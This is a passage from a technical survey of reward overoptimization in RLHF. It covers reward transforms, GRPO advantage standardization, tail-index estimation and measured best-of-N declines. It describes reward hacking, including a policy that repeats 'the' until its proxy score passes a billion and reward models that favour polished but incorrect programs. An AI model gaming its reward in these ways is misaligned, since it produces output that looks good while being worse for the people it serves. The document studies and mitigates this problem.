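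Developers can also use a response's rank u as the reward, where u is the fraction of the base policy's responses that it outscores. *InfAlign* (2024) calls this the calibrated reward. Under the base policy, it is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 however heavy the tail of the original scores, and strictly increasing transforms of the score don't change it. *InfAlign* then transforms the calibrated reward to suit the selection procedure the developer plans to use after training.

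The best-of-N distribution is exactly the optimum for one such reward, (N − 1)·ln u with β = 1, since weighting responses by exp((N − 1)·ln u) and normalizing gives the density N·u^(N−1). *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) uses this reward to train a policy to imitate best-of-N. The reward never exceeds zero, but with independent heavy-tailed errors, utility still returns to the base policy's average as N grows.

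### From Atari clipping to sigmoid rewards

In research on Atari video games, the usual reward is the change in the game's score, clipped to lie between −1 and 1. This puts games with different scoring systems on a common scale. Kwa and colleagues mention it as a case where changing the reward can be harmless, because the original reward was not the true goal. Clipping still changes the agent's incentives, since hitting two targets worth 1 point each now earns more reward than hitting one worth 500.

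For language models, Wang and colleagues derived a smoother transform from the Bradley–Terry model. They call a response good if it would beat a reference response, and they want the trained policy to weight each response by its probability of being good, raised to the power 1/β. The KL-penalized optimum does this if the reward is the logarithm of that probability, ln σ(U − U_ref), where U_ref is the reference response's score.

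This log-sigmoid reward is nearly linear far below the reference and levels off above it. If two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, then at β = 1 training on raw scores favours the second by a factor of 10, while training on the log-sigmoid reward favours it by a factor of 1.01.

Wang and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 models on public helpfulness and harmlessness data, using reward models with 220 million parameters. For helpfulness, they set the reference to the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, estimated by assuming the scores were Gaussian. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every KL divergence, whether judged with a larger reward model or a prompted PaLM 2 model. It also reduced two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference score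 without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and using the log-sigmoid without a reference made results worse.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability itself, σ(U − U_ref), as the reward, averaged over several reference responses. This reward is bounded below as well as above. They trained Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 examples with PPO and compared the result with seven other methods. The table gives win rates against the starting model after one pass through the data, as judged by DeepSeek-V3 and adjusted for response length.

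| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the tail. Min-max rescaling and standardizing are both linear at any given moment, yet min-max rescaling nearly matched the sigmoid and standardizing failed completely. One difference is the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. The range of 10,000 Gaussian scores is about 7.7 standard deviations, so dividing by the range shrinks the reward about 7.7 times as much as standardizing does. The sigmoid also shrinks score differences at least fourfold, because its slope is never more than 1/4. Fu and colleagues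 also found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 and lowering a ceiling on the reward each reduced reward hacking.

The sigmoid likely succeeded here because it gives little reward for further gains where the reward model is unreliable. The reward model's preferences tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements closely until it put a response's chance of beating the reference at about 0.8, and less closely above that. Fu and colleagues also argue that bounded rewards help PPO's critic, a second network that learns to predict future reward and learns poorly when rewards vary enormously. The theoretical cap on probability ratios can't explain the sigmoid's success, because the main runs used β = 0.005, for which exp(1/β) is about 10⁸⁷.

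The sigmoid mostly made good performance last longer rather than raising its peak. In a second pass through the data, it kept its high win rate while the next two methods declined. In further PPO experiments, it prevented a collapse on Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B but made little difference on Qwen3-4B. With GRPO, which has no critic, Llama's win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent with raw rewards and ended near 62 percent with the sigmoid. On Qwen3-4B, raw rewards did slightly better than the sigmoid, at 84 versus 81 percent.

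### Standardization within a group

GRPO samples a group of responses, or rollouts, to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update makes that response more or less likely.

Suppose seven of eight rollouts receive 0 and one receives an enormous reward R. The mean is R/8 and the standard deviation is R√7/8, so the outlier's advantage is

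(R − R/8)/(R√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65,

and each of the others gets −1/√7, or about −0.38. R cancels, so a reward of 1 and a reward of a billion produce the same update. (Software that divides by the sample standard deviation gives 2.47 and −0.35 instead.) In a group of G rollouts, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1).

GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group removes much of the incentive to seek extreme rewards. A reward of a billion that appears once in a million groups has no more influence than any other reward that is the only success in its group. But GRPO also reinforces a response that exploits a bug in the grader as strongly as a rare correct solution, and a developer who monitors only the advantages cannot see that one reward was enormous.

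The outlier also shrinks the differences among the other responses' advantages. Suppose the rewards are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The response with reward 6 has an advantage of 1.09, so training makes it more likely. If the 7 becomes 1,000, that advantage falls to −0.37, almost the same as the −0.39 for the worst response. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 5,000 groups of 16 real reward-model scores. Shifting one score by 16 standard deviations of the whole dataset left 3.6 percent of the original contrast among the other responses' advantages.

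Standardization can also undo a sigmoid's compression of high rewards. Suppose four responses beat the reference by 5, 6, 7 and 8 points. The sigmoid shrinks the gap between the best and worst from 3 points to 0.006. Standardizing the sigmoid's outputs widens the gap to 2.56, close to the 2.68 that results from standardizing the raw scores. This may be another reason the sigmoid helped less with GRPO than with PPO, since Fu and colleagues standardized the rewards after applying the sigmoid.

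For the same reason, standardization amplifies noise when a group's rewards barely differ. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that this noise in the update grows at least in inverse proportion to the variance of the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation improved both quality and diversity with a noisy learned reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that a variant called Dr. GRPO makes this change, leaving only the reward minus the group mean, so the size of an outlier matters again. In the example with seven zeros, a reward of 1,000 produces an advantage of 875.

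### Medians, ranks and bounded residuals

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median). This is meant to stop one high reward from raising the baseline so far that good responses get negative advantages. On grade-school mathematics, it raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 78.9 to 83.5 percent with two rollouts per prompt, plus one extra to define the median. With eight rollouts, the gain was only 0.07 points. The method therefore helps mainly with noisy baselines in small groups, and these experiments provide little evidence about how it handles enormous rewards.

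The formula can make matters worse when one reward, R, is enormous. If all the other rewards are zero, the median absolute deviation is also zero, and the outlier's advantage is R divided by the small constant that prevents division by zero. Li and colleagues prove that a robust centre alone is not enough, because as the outlier grows, either its advantage grows without limit or the differences among the other responses vanish.

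They bound each reward's distance r from a robust centre by replacing it with r/√(1 + (r/κ)²), which never exceeds κ in size. This resembles trimming but reduces extreme values smoothly instead of discarding them. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces each reward with the Gaussian quantile for its rank in the group. The largest possible advantage in a group of 256 is then 2.89, compared with 15.97 under ordinary standardization.

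The table compares the methods on a group with rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1,000.

| Method | Advantage of 1,000 | Advantage of 6 | Advantage of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 2.65 | −0.37 | −0.39 |
| Mean only | 872 | −122 | −128 |
| Median and median absolute deviation | 498 | 1.25 | −1.75 |
| Bounded distance from a robust centre, κ = 1 | 1.21 | 1.13 | −1.17 |
| Gaussian quantile of rank | 1.53 | 0.89 | −1.53 |

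The last two methods limit the outlier and preserve the other differences. Bounded distances kept 52 percent of the contrast in the test with real reward-model scores, but in training they raised a Qwen model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by only 1.0 point. Most of the full method's 4.0-point gain depended on a separate change to how it weights whole responses. Ranks spread out nearly equal rewards as widely as very different ones, so they can amplify noise.

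When rewards are only 0 or 1, a median baseline is 0 if most responses are wrong, so only the correct ones affect the update. If most are right, only the wrong ones do. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) criticizes the abrupt switch between these cases as a bias. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) uses it deliberately, replacing the median with an adjustable quantile, to reinforce rare successes on hard problems and discourage the remaining failures on easy ones.

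### When large outcomes matter

All these methods treat an extreme reward as a likely error. Kwa and colleagues give the counterexample of a stock-trading agent whose true objective, profit, is heavy-tailed. If its reward is bounded, the agent has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

Suppose one strategy earns 0.5 every day, while another earns 2 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 1,000 on the remaining day. The second loses 8.02 a day on average. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, it averages 0.98 and beats the first strategy's 0.5. Clipping causes the same problem when the reward is a program's measured speed-up and the rare large improvements matter most.

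Capping gains but not losses avoids the worst of this. If the developer caps gains at 1 but counts losses in full, the second strategy averages −9.01, so the agent avoids it. The log-sigmoid has this shape because it levels off for high scores but stays nearly linear for low ones. The agent still gets little or no extra reward for exceptional gains, and a few enormous losses can still make training unstable.

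The bound must also apply to each response because, by Kwa and colleagues' argument, bounding only the average score can leave utility near the base policy's. In the Pareto example, the policy that gains 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has an average score of 16.5. The sigmoid of that average is almost exactly 1, so with β = 1 the objective is within about 0.0003 of its upper limit, and improving the policy's ordinary responses would add almost nothing. If the sigmoid applies to each response instead, the same change in policy raises the average reward by less than 0.00001, less than the KL penalty.

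## Estimating a tail from samples

In a sample of 10,000 scores, only 100 lie in the top 1 percent and only 10 in the top 0.1 percent. Using only scores further out gives a closer view of the tail's true shape but leaves fewer scores to measure it with, and every method of estimating a tail has to balance the two.

### Quantile and log-survival plots

A normal quantile plot gives a visual comparison of a sample with a Gaussian. It plots the i-th highest of n scores against the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability (i − 0.5)/n. Gaussian scores fall near a straight line, and scores with a heavier upper tail bend upwards at the right. An exponential quantile plot uses an exponential distribution instead. It is more useful for KL penalties because the exponential is the boundary between light and heavy tails, whereas scores can bend upwards on the normal plot and still be light-tailed.

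On the exponential plot, the top 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent are equally spaced along the horizontal axis. From each of these points to the next, standard Gaussian scores rise by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Exponential scores with mean 1 rise by 2.3 each time, and standard log-normal scores rise by 6.6, 11.7 and 19.2. However, the last few points on the plot are unreliable. For exponential scores, the highest point has a standard deviation of about 1.3 however large the sample, compared with 0.3 for the tenth highest, so a single outlier is weak evidence of a heavy tail.

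A log-survival plot graphs the logarithm of the fraction of scores above x against x. Exponential scores give a straight line, Gaussian scores give a curve that steepens, and heavy-tailed scores give one that flattens. A power law gives a straight line if the horizontal axis is ln x instead, with slope −1/ξ, where ξ is the tail index.

Gui and colleagues recommend making this plot from the scores of low-quality responses only. If utility is 0 or 1, an incorrect response's score is all error, so the plot shows the error's tail, provided error is independent of quality. The steepness of the curve at high scores approaches the limit of r(x), which determines whether best-of-N ends at the best outputs, at a plateau or back at the base policy's average. If error depends on quality, the developer also needs the scores of correct responses, because the ratio of the score densities for correct and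 incorrect responses determines how likely a top-scoring response is to be correct.

### The Hill estimator

Bruce Hill's 1975 estimator puts a number on a power-law tail. Above a high level u, such a tail satisfies P(U > x)/P(U > u) = (x/u)^(−1/ξ). The logarithm of U/u then has an exponential distribution with mean ξ, so averaging these logarithms estimates ξ. With the scores sorted as x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ …, and the (k+1)-th highest as the cut-off,

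ξ̂ = (1/k) · Σ ln(xᵢ/xₖ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to k.

Suppose the six highest scores in a sample are 30, 18, 12, 10, 8 and 6. With k = 5, the cut-off is 6, and the ratios of the five higher scores to it are 5, 3, 2, 1.67 and 1.33. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.61, 1.10, 0.69, 0.51 and 0.29, and their average, 0.84, is the estimate ξ̂. Its standard error is about ξ̂/√k, or 0.38. For k from 1 to 4, the estimates are 0.51, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.69.

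The estimator has two weaknesses that matter for reward models. First, it depends on where zero is, and the zero of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary because the training data determine only differences between scores. Adding 10 to all six scores doesn't change their ranking or the true tail index, but it lowers the estimate at k = 5 from 0.84 to 0.43. Second, the estimate is positive unless the top scores are tied, so it can't indicate a thin tail by being zero or negative. The table gives the values the estimate approaches in very large samples.

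| Distribution | True ξ | Using the top 5% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 0 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Log-normal (its logarithm is a standard Gaussian) | 0 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Pareto, exponent 3, minimum 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The log-normal and the Student-t are almost impossible to tell apart at the top 1 percent. The gap between them there is 0.02, smaller than the standard error of about 0.03 with 10,000 scores. At the top 0.1 percent the gap is 0.06, but it would take about 100,000 scores for that gap to equal two standard errors.

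### Choosing the cut-off

According to *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017), k must grow without limit while k/n shrinks to zero for the estimate to converge to the true ξ. This condition does not determine k for a given sample. A small k makes the estimate noisy, and a large k biases it by including scores that are not in the tail. *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011) argues that no single k is optimal even for one dataset, because only some uses can tolerate bias in return for lower variance. It also warns that the standard bootstrap, which resamples the data, does not capture the bias properly.

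The usual approach is to draw a Hill plot, which graphs the estimate against k, and look for a level stretch. *Subsampling Extremes* (2012) describes Hill's own rule, which was to stop increasing k just before the gaps between successive log scores fail a test for an exponential distribution.

A level stretch can be misleading. *Threshold selection and trimming in extremes* (2019) gives a log-gamma example in which the plot is stable up to k of about 500 but the estimates are badly biased. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* simulates a distribution with a tail exponent of 1.8 (ξ = 0.56). The plot levels off for k between 200 and 400, at an exponent of about 2.85 (ξ = 0.35), and only estimates with k below 50 are close to the true value. Neighbouring estimates also share most of their data, so a smooth stretch is weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates.

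Kwa and colleagues reasonably treat a Hill plot with no level stretch as providing no evidence of a heavy tail. But such a plot is not evidence of a light tail either, because *Threshold selection and trimming in extremes* finds no reliable level stretch in its Student-t example, whose tail is a power law.

Automatic rules for choosing the threshold still depend on a human choice of which values to search. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) applies one such rule to rainfall data. The rule selects the top 54 observations when it searches all non-zero values, but the top 20 when it searches fewer than 1,000 of the largest. The estimate of ξ hardly changes here, from 0.29 to 0.28.

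### Peaks over threshold

The peaks-over-threshold method can also estimate zero or negative values of ξ. It relies on the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, a counterpart of the limit theorem for maxima. Under the same broad conditions, the amount by which scores exceed a high threshold u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution,

P(U − u > y, given U > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). The procedure has four steps:

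1. Choose a threshold, such as the 95th percentile of the scores.
2. Subtract it from every score above it to get the excesses.
3. Find the ξ and σ that make these excesses most probable.
4. Repeat at other thresholds to check that ξ stays roughly the same.

The fit uses only the excesses, so adding a constant to every score does not change it. But its estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√n for n excesses, which is larger than the Hill estimator's. For a true power law with ξ = 1/3, it is four times as large, so matching the Hill estimator's precision takes 16 times as many excesses.

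*A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) describes two plots for choosing the threshold and notes that both require subjective judgement. A threshold-stability plot shows the estimated ξ and its uncertainty at each threshold, and the analyst picks the lowest threshold above which ξ looks constant. A mean residual life plot shows the average excess, which is the average amount by which scores above each threshold exceed it. If the generalized Pareto fits and ξ is below 1, the average excess is linear in the threshold, with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). For example, Pareto scores with exponent 3 have an average excess of 5 at a threshold of 10 and 10 at a threshold of 20. For exponential scores the average excess is the same at every threshold, and for Gaussian scores it falls as the threshold rises.

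### What an estimate near zero leaves open

Log-normal scores and Weibull scores with θ below 1 are heavy-tailed even though their ξ is zero, so an estimate of ξ near zero does not show that a KL penalty will limit the average score.

Even a perfect generalized Pareto fit at practical thresholds may not show whether a tail is heavy. For example, a Weibull distribution with θ = 0.8 is heavy-tailed, but the generalized Pareto that best fits it above the 99th percentile has ξ of roughly 0.05, and this value shrinks towards zero at higher thresholds. Distinguishing 0.05 from zero takes well over 1,000 excesses, and so more than 100,000 scores. An exponential quantile plot tests the actual boundary between light and heavy tails, but the Weibull's slight upward bend is just as hard to see, and the plot covers only the sampled range.

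The score U = X + V can also have a different tail from the error X. If X is independent of the utility V, a heavy-tailed error always makes the score heavy-tailed, because at least half of all outputs have a utility of at least the median, m, so P(U > t) is at least half of P(X > t − m). A light-tailed score would then rule out a heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues call light-tailed scores a strong indication of light-tailed error, but without independence, heavy tails in utility and error can cancel and leave the score light-tailed.

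### A preregistered test on toxicity scores

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether ξ reveals differences between language models that simpler statistics miss. The test covered four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each wrote one completion for each of 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard dataset, and a classifier called Detoxify gave each completion a toxicity probability. Zhou fixed the hypotheses, tolerances and decision rules before the full runs. Two models could count as differing in tail shape only if they passed five checks:

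1. Their mean scores are practically equal. On the logit scale, ln(s/(1 − s)), the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference must lie within ±0.10.
2. Their average scores in the worst tenth of completions are practically equal, within ±0.20.
3. Each has enough scores above the threshold, at least 500 by default.
4. The generalized Pareto fits both, according to an Anderson–Darling goodness-of-fit test.
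5. Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points either way.

The confidence intervals for ξ then had to be separate, and the estimates had to differ by more than 0.10. To detect a difference of Δ between two models 80 percent of the time at the usual 5 percent significance level, each needs about

15.7·(1 + ξ)²/Δ²

scores above the threshold. With ξ near zero, that is 393 for a difference of 0.20, 1,570 for 0.10 and 6,280 for 0.05. At the 95th percentile, 1,570 exceedances require 31,400 prompts, so 30,000 prompts fall slightly short. If ξ is 0.9, the requirement for a difference of 0.10 rises to about 5,700 exceedances.

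**Sample size.** In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared a Qwen model with a copy whose input embeddings had added noise. The estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, and both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. But each estimate came from only 100 scores, so the difference of 0.28 was about one standard error. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

The tails in the full runs initially looked very heavy, but they did not on the logit scale. The goodness-of-fit test rejects a fit when the p-value is below 0.05.

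| Model | ξ from probabilities, top 5% | Fit, p-value | ξ from logits, top 1% | Fit, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.080 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.004 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.21 | 0.002 | −0.18 | 0.25 |

Zhou attributes the high values of ξ to the ceiling at 1, where many toxic completions pile up. But a pile-up against a ceiling pushes ξ towards −1, so the ceiling explains the estimate of −1.01 for Mistral-Nemo's probabilities at the top 1 percent more convincingly than it explains values near +1. Most toxicity probabilities were tiny, averaging about 0.003 for Qwen, and the logit of a small probability s is nearly ln s. Since the logarithm of a power-law variable is exponentially distributed, the logit transform would bring ξ close to zero even if the small probabilities followed a power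 law. The tail index depends on the scale, and the relevant scale for overoptimization is the one the optimizer uses.

On the logit scale, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four checks, and their estimates differed by 0.139, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. No pair did so at any other threshold, and this result failed the stability check. Across a wider range of thresholds, Qwen's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.17, which is larger than the difference between the two models. Reporting only the 97th percentile would have produced a false positive.

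No pair qualified in the final comparison, at the 99th percentile. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had practically equal means and worst-tenth averages, and their tail estimates differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals. This is weak evidence that the tails are the same, because the top 1 percent of 30,000 completions is only 300 scores. The protocol's minimum is 500, and by Zhou's formula, a sample of 300 is enough to reliably detect only differences above about 0.23. Zhou also acknowledges choosing the logit scale and the final threshold after seeing the data.

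Zhou then rescored the same completions by how improbable their tokens were under a Qwen model, a measure with no upper limit. The generalized Pareto failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at all three thresholds. The highest-scoring completions included website code, stray end markers and other unusual text. Because the tail mixed different kinds of output, no single ξ described it. The same could happen with a reward model whose top scores come from several unrelated faults.

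In simulations with known values of ξ, at most 4 percent of pairs with no true difference passed the final two criteria. When both members of a pair had 1,500 exceedances, 90 percent of pairs with a true difference of 0.15 passed, but never more than about 46 percent of those with a difference of exactly 0.10. The protocol has been shown to reject false positives but not to recognize a genuine difference in real data, because no real dataset has yet passed all five checks.

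### Using labelled outcomes instead

A developer who can check answers does not need to estimate ξ. Gui and colleagues measure whether quality falls among the top-ranked responses. Their tail excess is the average utility of the top fraction of responses minus the average utility of all responses. A negative value means that the responses best-of-N tends to select are worse on average than random ones. Since the statistic uses reward scores only to rank responses, it is the same on the probability and logit scales.

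They have 32 labelled responses per prompt. For each prompt in one half of the set, they subtract the accuracy of all 32 responses from the accuracy of the top four, then average the differences. If the average is negative, they choose the N from 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 with the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise they keep N = 32. They test the choice on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

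A developer can choose the cap without further sampling. If N of a prompt's K responses are drawn at random, the chance that the highest-scoring one drawn ranks j-th from the bottom among all K is C(j−1, N−1)/C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose there are four responses per prompt, and accuracy from the lowest to the highest rank is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. Best-of-N accuracy is then 0.475, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.40 for N from 1 to 4, so the best cap is 2. The top quarter has a tail excess of −0.075.

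Gui and colleagues tested the procedure on 65 combinations of task and reward model, each split into two halves. The chosen cap clearly improved held-out accuracy in nine of the 130 halves. When one of these nine was compared with one of the other 121, the tail excess ranked it as riskier 98 percent of the time. Low accuracy at ranking pairs of responses ranked it as riskier 97 percent of the time, which is not a significant difference. The spread of the top scores, which requires no labels, was right only 36 percent of the time, worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the six combinations with a negative tail excess, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. A softer rule that favours high ranks without always choosing the top one did equally well.

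The width of the top group has little effect on detection, with rates of 97 and 98 percent using the top two and top eight responses, but it does affect which budgets the check covers. The top eighth of responses mainly determines results around N = 8, and a fault confined to the top 1 percent could go unnoticed.

### Why no sample certifies larger budgets

Gui and colleagues prove that no best-of-N curve measured up to N = K can rule out a later decline. Suppose the highest-scoring fraction δ of outputs is bad, with δ far below 1/K. Up to N = K, this changes the curve by at most K·δ times the range of utility, which is too small to detect if δ is small enough. As N grows beyond 1/δ, nearly every selected output is bad. For example, if K is 10,000 and δ is one in 10 million, the measured curve moves by at most 0.1 percent of the range, but at N = 10 million, 63 percent of selected outputs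 are bad.

Extrapolating further requires an assumption about the tail's shape, and a small error in that shape produces larger errors in the estimated score the further one extrapolates. Suppose a developer fits a generalized Pareto to 1,500 scores above the 95th percentile and estimates ξ = 0, with two standard errors either way spanning about −0.05 to 0.05. The score that one output in a million exceeds is then 8.4σ above the threshold if ξ = −0.05, 10.8σ if ξ = 0 and 14.4σ if ξ = 0.05. This range assumes that the formula is exactly right and σ is known, and it applies only to the score, not to utility.

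A sample can give some assurance about best-of-n selection when n is well below the sample size. Suppose a grading fault affects a fixed share of responses at random, and a developer finds no affected response among 30,000 labelled ones. The developer can then be 95 percent confident that the fault affects fewer than one response in 10,000. At that rate, an affected response would appear in at most 1 percent of best-of-100 runs, but could appear in up to 63 percent of best-of-10,000 runs.

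## What has been measured in reward models and training

Researchers have measured the tails of reward model scores by scoring sampled outputs and by searching for outputs that score as highly as possible. Sampled scores mostly look light-tailed, but searches can find outputs that score far above any in the samples.

### The 2024 measurements

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had the chat model Llama 2 7B write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

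| Reward model and input | Shape of the scores | Evidence about the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, random tokens | Close to Gaussian | Light |
| Starling, random tokens | Slight right skew, heavier-tailed than a Gaussian | Unclear: one outlier on the exponential quantile plot, and a Hill estimate near 0.20 over part of its range |
| Starling, text from Llama | Left skew, roughly Gaussian | Light: the exponential plot bends downwards, and the Hill plot never levels off |

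The Hill estimate of 0.20 is weak evidence of a heavy tail, because Gaussian and exponential scores can produce similar estimates. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the results for Llama's text, since a language model is a more realistic base policy than a random string generator.

They then ran an automated search for strings that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's own text. If a policy produced this string 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama, its average score would rise by only 0.026, but its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35 nats, because Llama's probability of writing the string is about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only responses that score in the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's. Catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty requires a large gain in score at a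 small divergence, which this string does not provide. To raise the policy's average by 15 points at the same 1 percent rate, the string would have to score about 1,500.

These results suggest light tails but are not conclusive. A type of response that Llama writes once in 5,000 attempts has a 4 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 16,000, and RL can reach much rarer responses in stages. The sampled texts also began with random tokens, whereas the theorem about KL penalties concerns the scores of different responses to the same prompt.

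The 13.35 nats figure makes the search look like stronger evidence than it is. Llama gives the winning string a probability of about e⁻¹⁰ per token, close to that of picking tokens at random from its vocabulary of 32,000. A search that also favoured plausible text might have found similar scores at a far smaller divergence. The construction in the theorem also raises the probability of every response whose reward is above a threshold, and together these responses can be much more probable than any single string.

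They also tested whether training would exploit a heavy tail if there were one. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a reward model's score as the true utility. The proxy score was this utility plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but contained "the" more often than usual. Later the policy wrote "the" over and over, and the proxy score passed one billion.

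This shows that an adjustable KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent the failure. But the error was unusually easy to exploit because a policy could increase it one word at a time, which may not be possible with an error in a real reward model. Kwa and colleagues note that the result depends on training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented the failure.

### Declines in accuracy on real tasks

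Gui and colleagues looked for declines in quality without estimating a tail index. They used public data containing responses from four language models released in 2024, with 32 responses to each of about 510 prompts per task. The five tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, multiple-choice questions across many subjects, instruction following and short Python programs. Thirteen reward models scored the responses for every task, giving 65 combinations of reward model and task.

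In 59 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. In the other six, all on the Python benchmark MBPP+, it was less accurate. In the table, the loss is the fall in accuracy from the best N to N = 32, and the last column shows how much accuracy improved on held-out prompts when N was capped at a value chosen using the other half of the data.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Loss by N = 32 (points) | Held-out gain from the cap (points, 95% interval) |
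|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 | 5.9 (2.4 to 9.3) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 | 3.9 (0.1 to 7.8) |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 | 16.5 (12.8 to 20.2) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 | 17.1 (13.2 to 21.3) |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 | 7.6 (3.0 to 11.9) |

After correction for multiple tests, the gains for Skywork and InternLM2-1.8B are no longer significant. Across all 65 combinations, the cap raised accuracy by only 0.85 points on average, because it left N at 32 in most of them.

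Most of these failures extend beyond the tail. Four of the six reward models ranked incorrect programs above correct ones more often than not, so even choosing the higher-scoring of two programs lowered accuracy. Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall, the pattern that the theory of heavy-tailed error predicts. Nemotron failed despite having 340 billion parameters.

The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, the top eighth by Eurus score were 13.0 points more accurate than average. Among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top eighth were 12.7 points less accurate than average, and best-of-N accuracy fell by 17.8 points from its peak to N = 32. The other five reward models also did well on programs from some models and badly on programs from others. A developer therefore cannot test a reward model on one policy and assume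 the result holds for every other policy.

The highest-scoring incorrect programs looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13 percent longer, and more of them parsed as Python without errors, included a description of the function and had an explanation outside the code, but fewer contained worked examples or checks. This is consistent with reward models favouring good presentation, but Gui and colleagues did not test whether these features caused the high scores.

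The data include only 32 responses per prompt, so they don't show what happens at larger budgets. In the experiments on correct and incorrect answers, however, average accuracy was still rising at N = 8,192.

### A decline that depended on formatting

Gui and colleagues also ran a controlled test on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each problem, and four reward models scored the same answers under different conditions. With both the question and the answer as input, none of the reward models showed a statistically clear decline up to N = 256.

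When they then removed the question, accuracy for one of the four, Tulu 3 8B, peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 points lower by N = 256 (95 percent interval 3.2 to 8.8). Results from two further conditions count against the natural explanation that a reward model can't judge an answer without the question.

| What Tulu received | Pairs ranked correctly | Accuracy of the top 1%, relative to average (points) | Best N | Loss by N = 256 (points) |
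|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5, not significant |
| Answer alone | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8, not significant |
| A different question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0, not significant |

Replacing the question with a placeholder removed the same information as the answer-only condition but caused no clear decline. The placeholder kept the usual format of a user's question followed by an assistant's reply, while the answer-only condition presented the answer as if the user had written it. This unusual format may have caused much of the failure. In the answer-only condition, Tulu's highest-scoring answers were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and were less likely to state a final answer in the expected form.

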